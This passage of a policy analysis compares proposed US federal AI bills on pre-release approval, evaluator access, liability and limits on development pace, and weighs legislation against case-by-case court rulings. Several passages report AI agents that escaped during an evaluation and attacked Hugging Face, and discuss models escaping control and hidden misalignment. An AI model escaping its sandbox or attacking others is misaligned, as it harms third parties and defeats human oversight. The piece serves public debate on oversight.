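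No channel offers an easy way to order the whole industry to slow down either. Even the nonprofits' suit to halt development would cover only the five companies it names. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since called for standards to keep people in control of AI, as Hashim and colleagues reported in December. If the companies used those standards to limit one another's models, they would face the same antitrust problem.

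### What the three federal bills would add

Congress could set safety standards for every developer at once, give evaluators access that a company can't revoke, and order a slowdown without needing competitors to agree on one. The three main bills differ in how much of this they would do.

The FRONTIER Act began in July 2026 as a bipartisan bill that would have set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill, and its original sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined her version. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. The comparison below follows Hashim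 and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | No binding federal safety standards | Required | Models must meet government standards |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside each company |
| New liability rule | Not a central feature | Not a central feature | For models' unintended actions against third parties |
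| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes | Yes, with emergency orders available almost at once |
| Limits on the pace of development | Not a central feature | Not a central feature | Yes |

Without binding standards, the power to block models under the FRONTIER Act could leave developers as unsure of what would satisfy officials as the June 2026 export ban did. MONITOR would give developers a clearer process by requiring approval before each advanced model is released. But that approval would come too late if a model escaped while its developer was still testing it.

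The SAFE AI Act would do the most about internal dangers because government evaluators would test models before internal deployment as well as before release. They could see evidence that a company would otherwise redact, and the company could not turn them away. They would still lack a reliable way to detect hidden misalignment. Testing would also carry risks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during an evaluation, so the evaluators would need the power to inspect a sandbox before a test began, as well as read the results.

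SAFE's liability rule would help a company such as Hugging Face, which would otherwise have to show that OpenAI was careless or knew what its agents were doing. It could also give developers more reason to search their systems for escaped agents before a victim noticed one. But it would not solve the problem of a catastrophe that costs more than the developer owns.

The draft's limits on pace address the race directly. CAISI, the federal center that tests frontier models, could make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources they use to develop them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. A company that slowed down on a federal regulator's order would not need an agreement with its rivals, so it would have a much stronger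 defense against an antitrust suit. Limits on computing power would be easier to check than limits on capability, because people disagree about how to measure capability. Neither kind of limit would bind developers in other countries.

A power to block models also carries political risks. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed how officials can use a security law against a developer that criticizes them. Under a licensing law, a hostile administration could delay that company's next model and call the delay a safety decision. Published standards, written reasons and quick court review would reduce this risk, but they would make it harder to stop a truly dangerous model in time. SAFE's emergency orders would need particularly careful drafting, because they could take effect long before most of the bill's standards.

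Developers are lobbying for their own federal bills. Anthropic shared a draft with Congress, and it later leaked. Mowshowitz thought it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have preempted so much state law. Such a bill would now displace more state law than it would have a year ago, since Illinois has joined California and New York in passing a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

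### Should Congress wait for more cases?

Some people would rather let courts develop the law case by case. Judges rule on events that have already happened, after hearing evidence from both sides, and later judges can correct a bad rule without waiting for Congress. The economist Paul Rubin argued in *Why Is the Common Law Efficient?* (1977) that people have more reason to fight wasteful rules in court than useful ones, so the law tends to improve over time. Legislators who act early have to guess which rules will be needed. In 1865, Britain's Parliament required someone with a red flag to walk ahead of every self-propelled vehicle on the road, and cars needed an escort on foot until 1896.

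California's legislature wrote SB 53 before the Hugging Face attack, and the law's definition of a critical safety incident does not fit break-ins well. A legislature writing the same law today would probably include them. Lawmakers have also learned from the lawsuits over chatbots, because the chat logs showed which safeguards failed and in what circumstances.

Courts learn only from cases they decide, so they lost a chance to learn when Character Technologies settled and when Hugging Face chose to negotiate.

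The strongest reply to the case-by-case view is that some disasters leave no chance to apply their lessons to a later case. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid antibiotic without testing whether its solvent was poisonous, and more than 100 people died. No law required such a test. Federal inspectors could seize the medicine only because its label called it an "elixir", which wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Inspectors had recovered most of the medicine before anyone drank it, which they could not have done with a contagious virus.

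Congress can use different methods for different dangers. Courts can keep working out what a chatbot maker owes a distressed teenager, because each mistake is terrible but limited, and they can correct the rule in the next case. Lawmakers have a much better reason to act on near misses when the danger is an engineered epidemic or a model that escapes human control. They could limit the harm from guessing wrong by writing a narrow law with an expiry date, which would force them to review it once they knew more.
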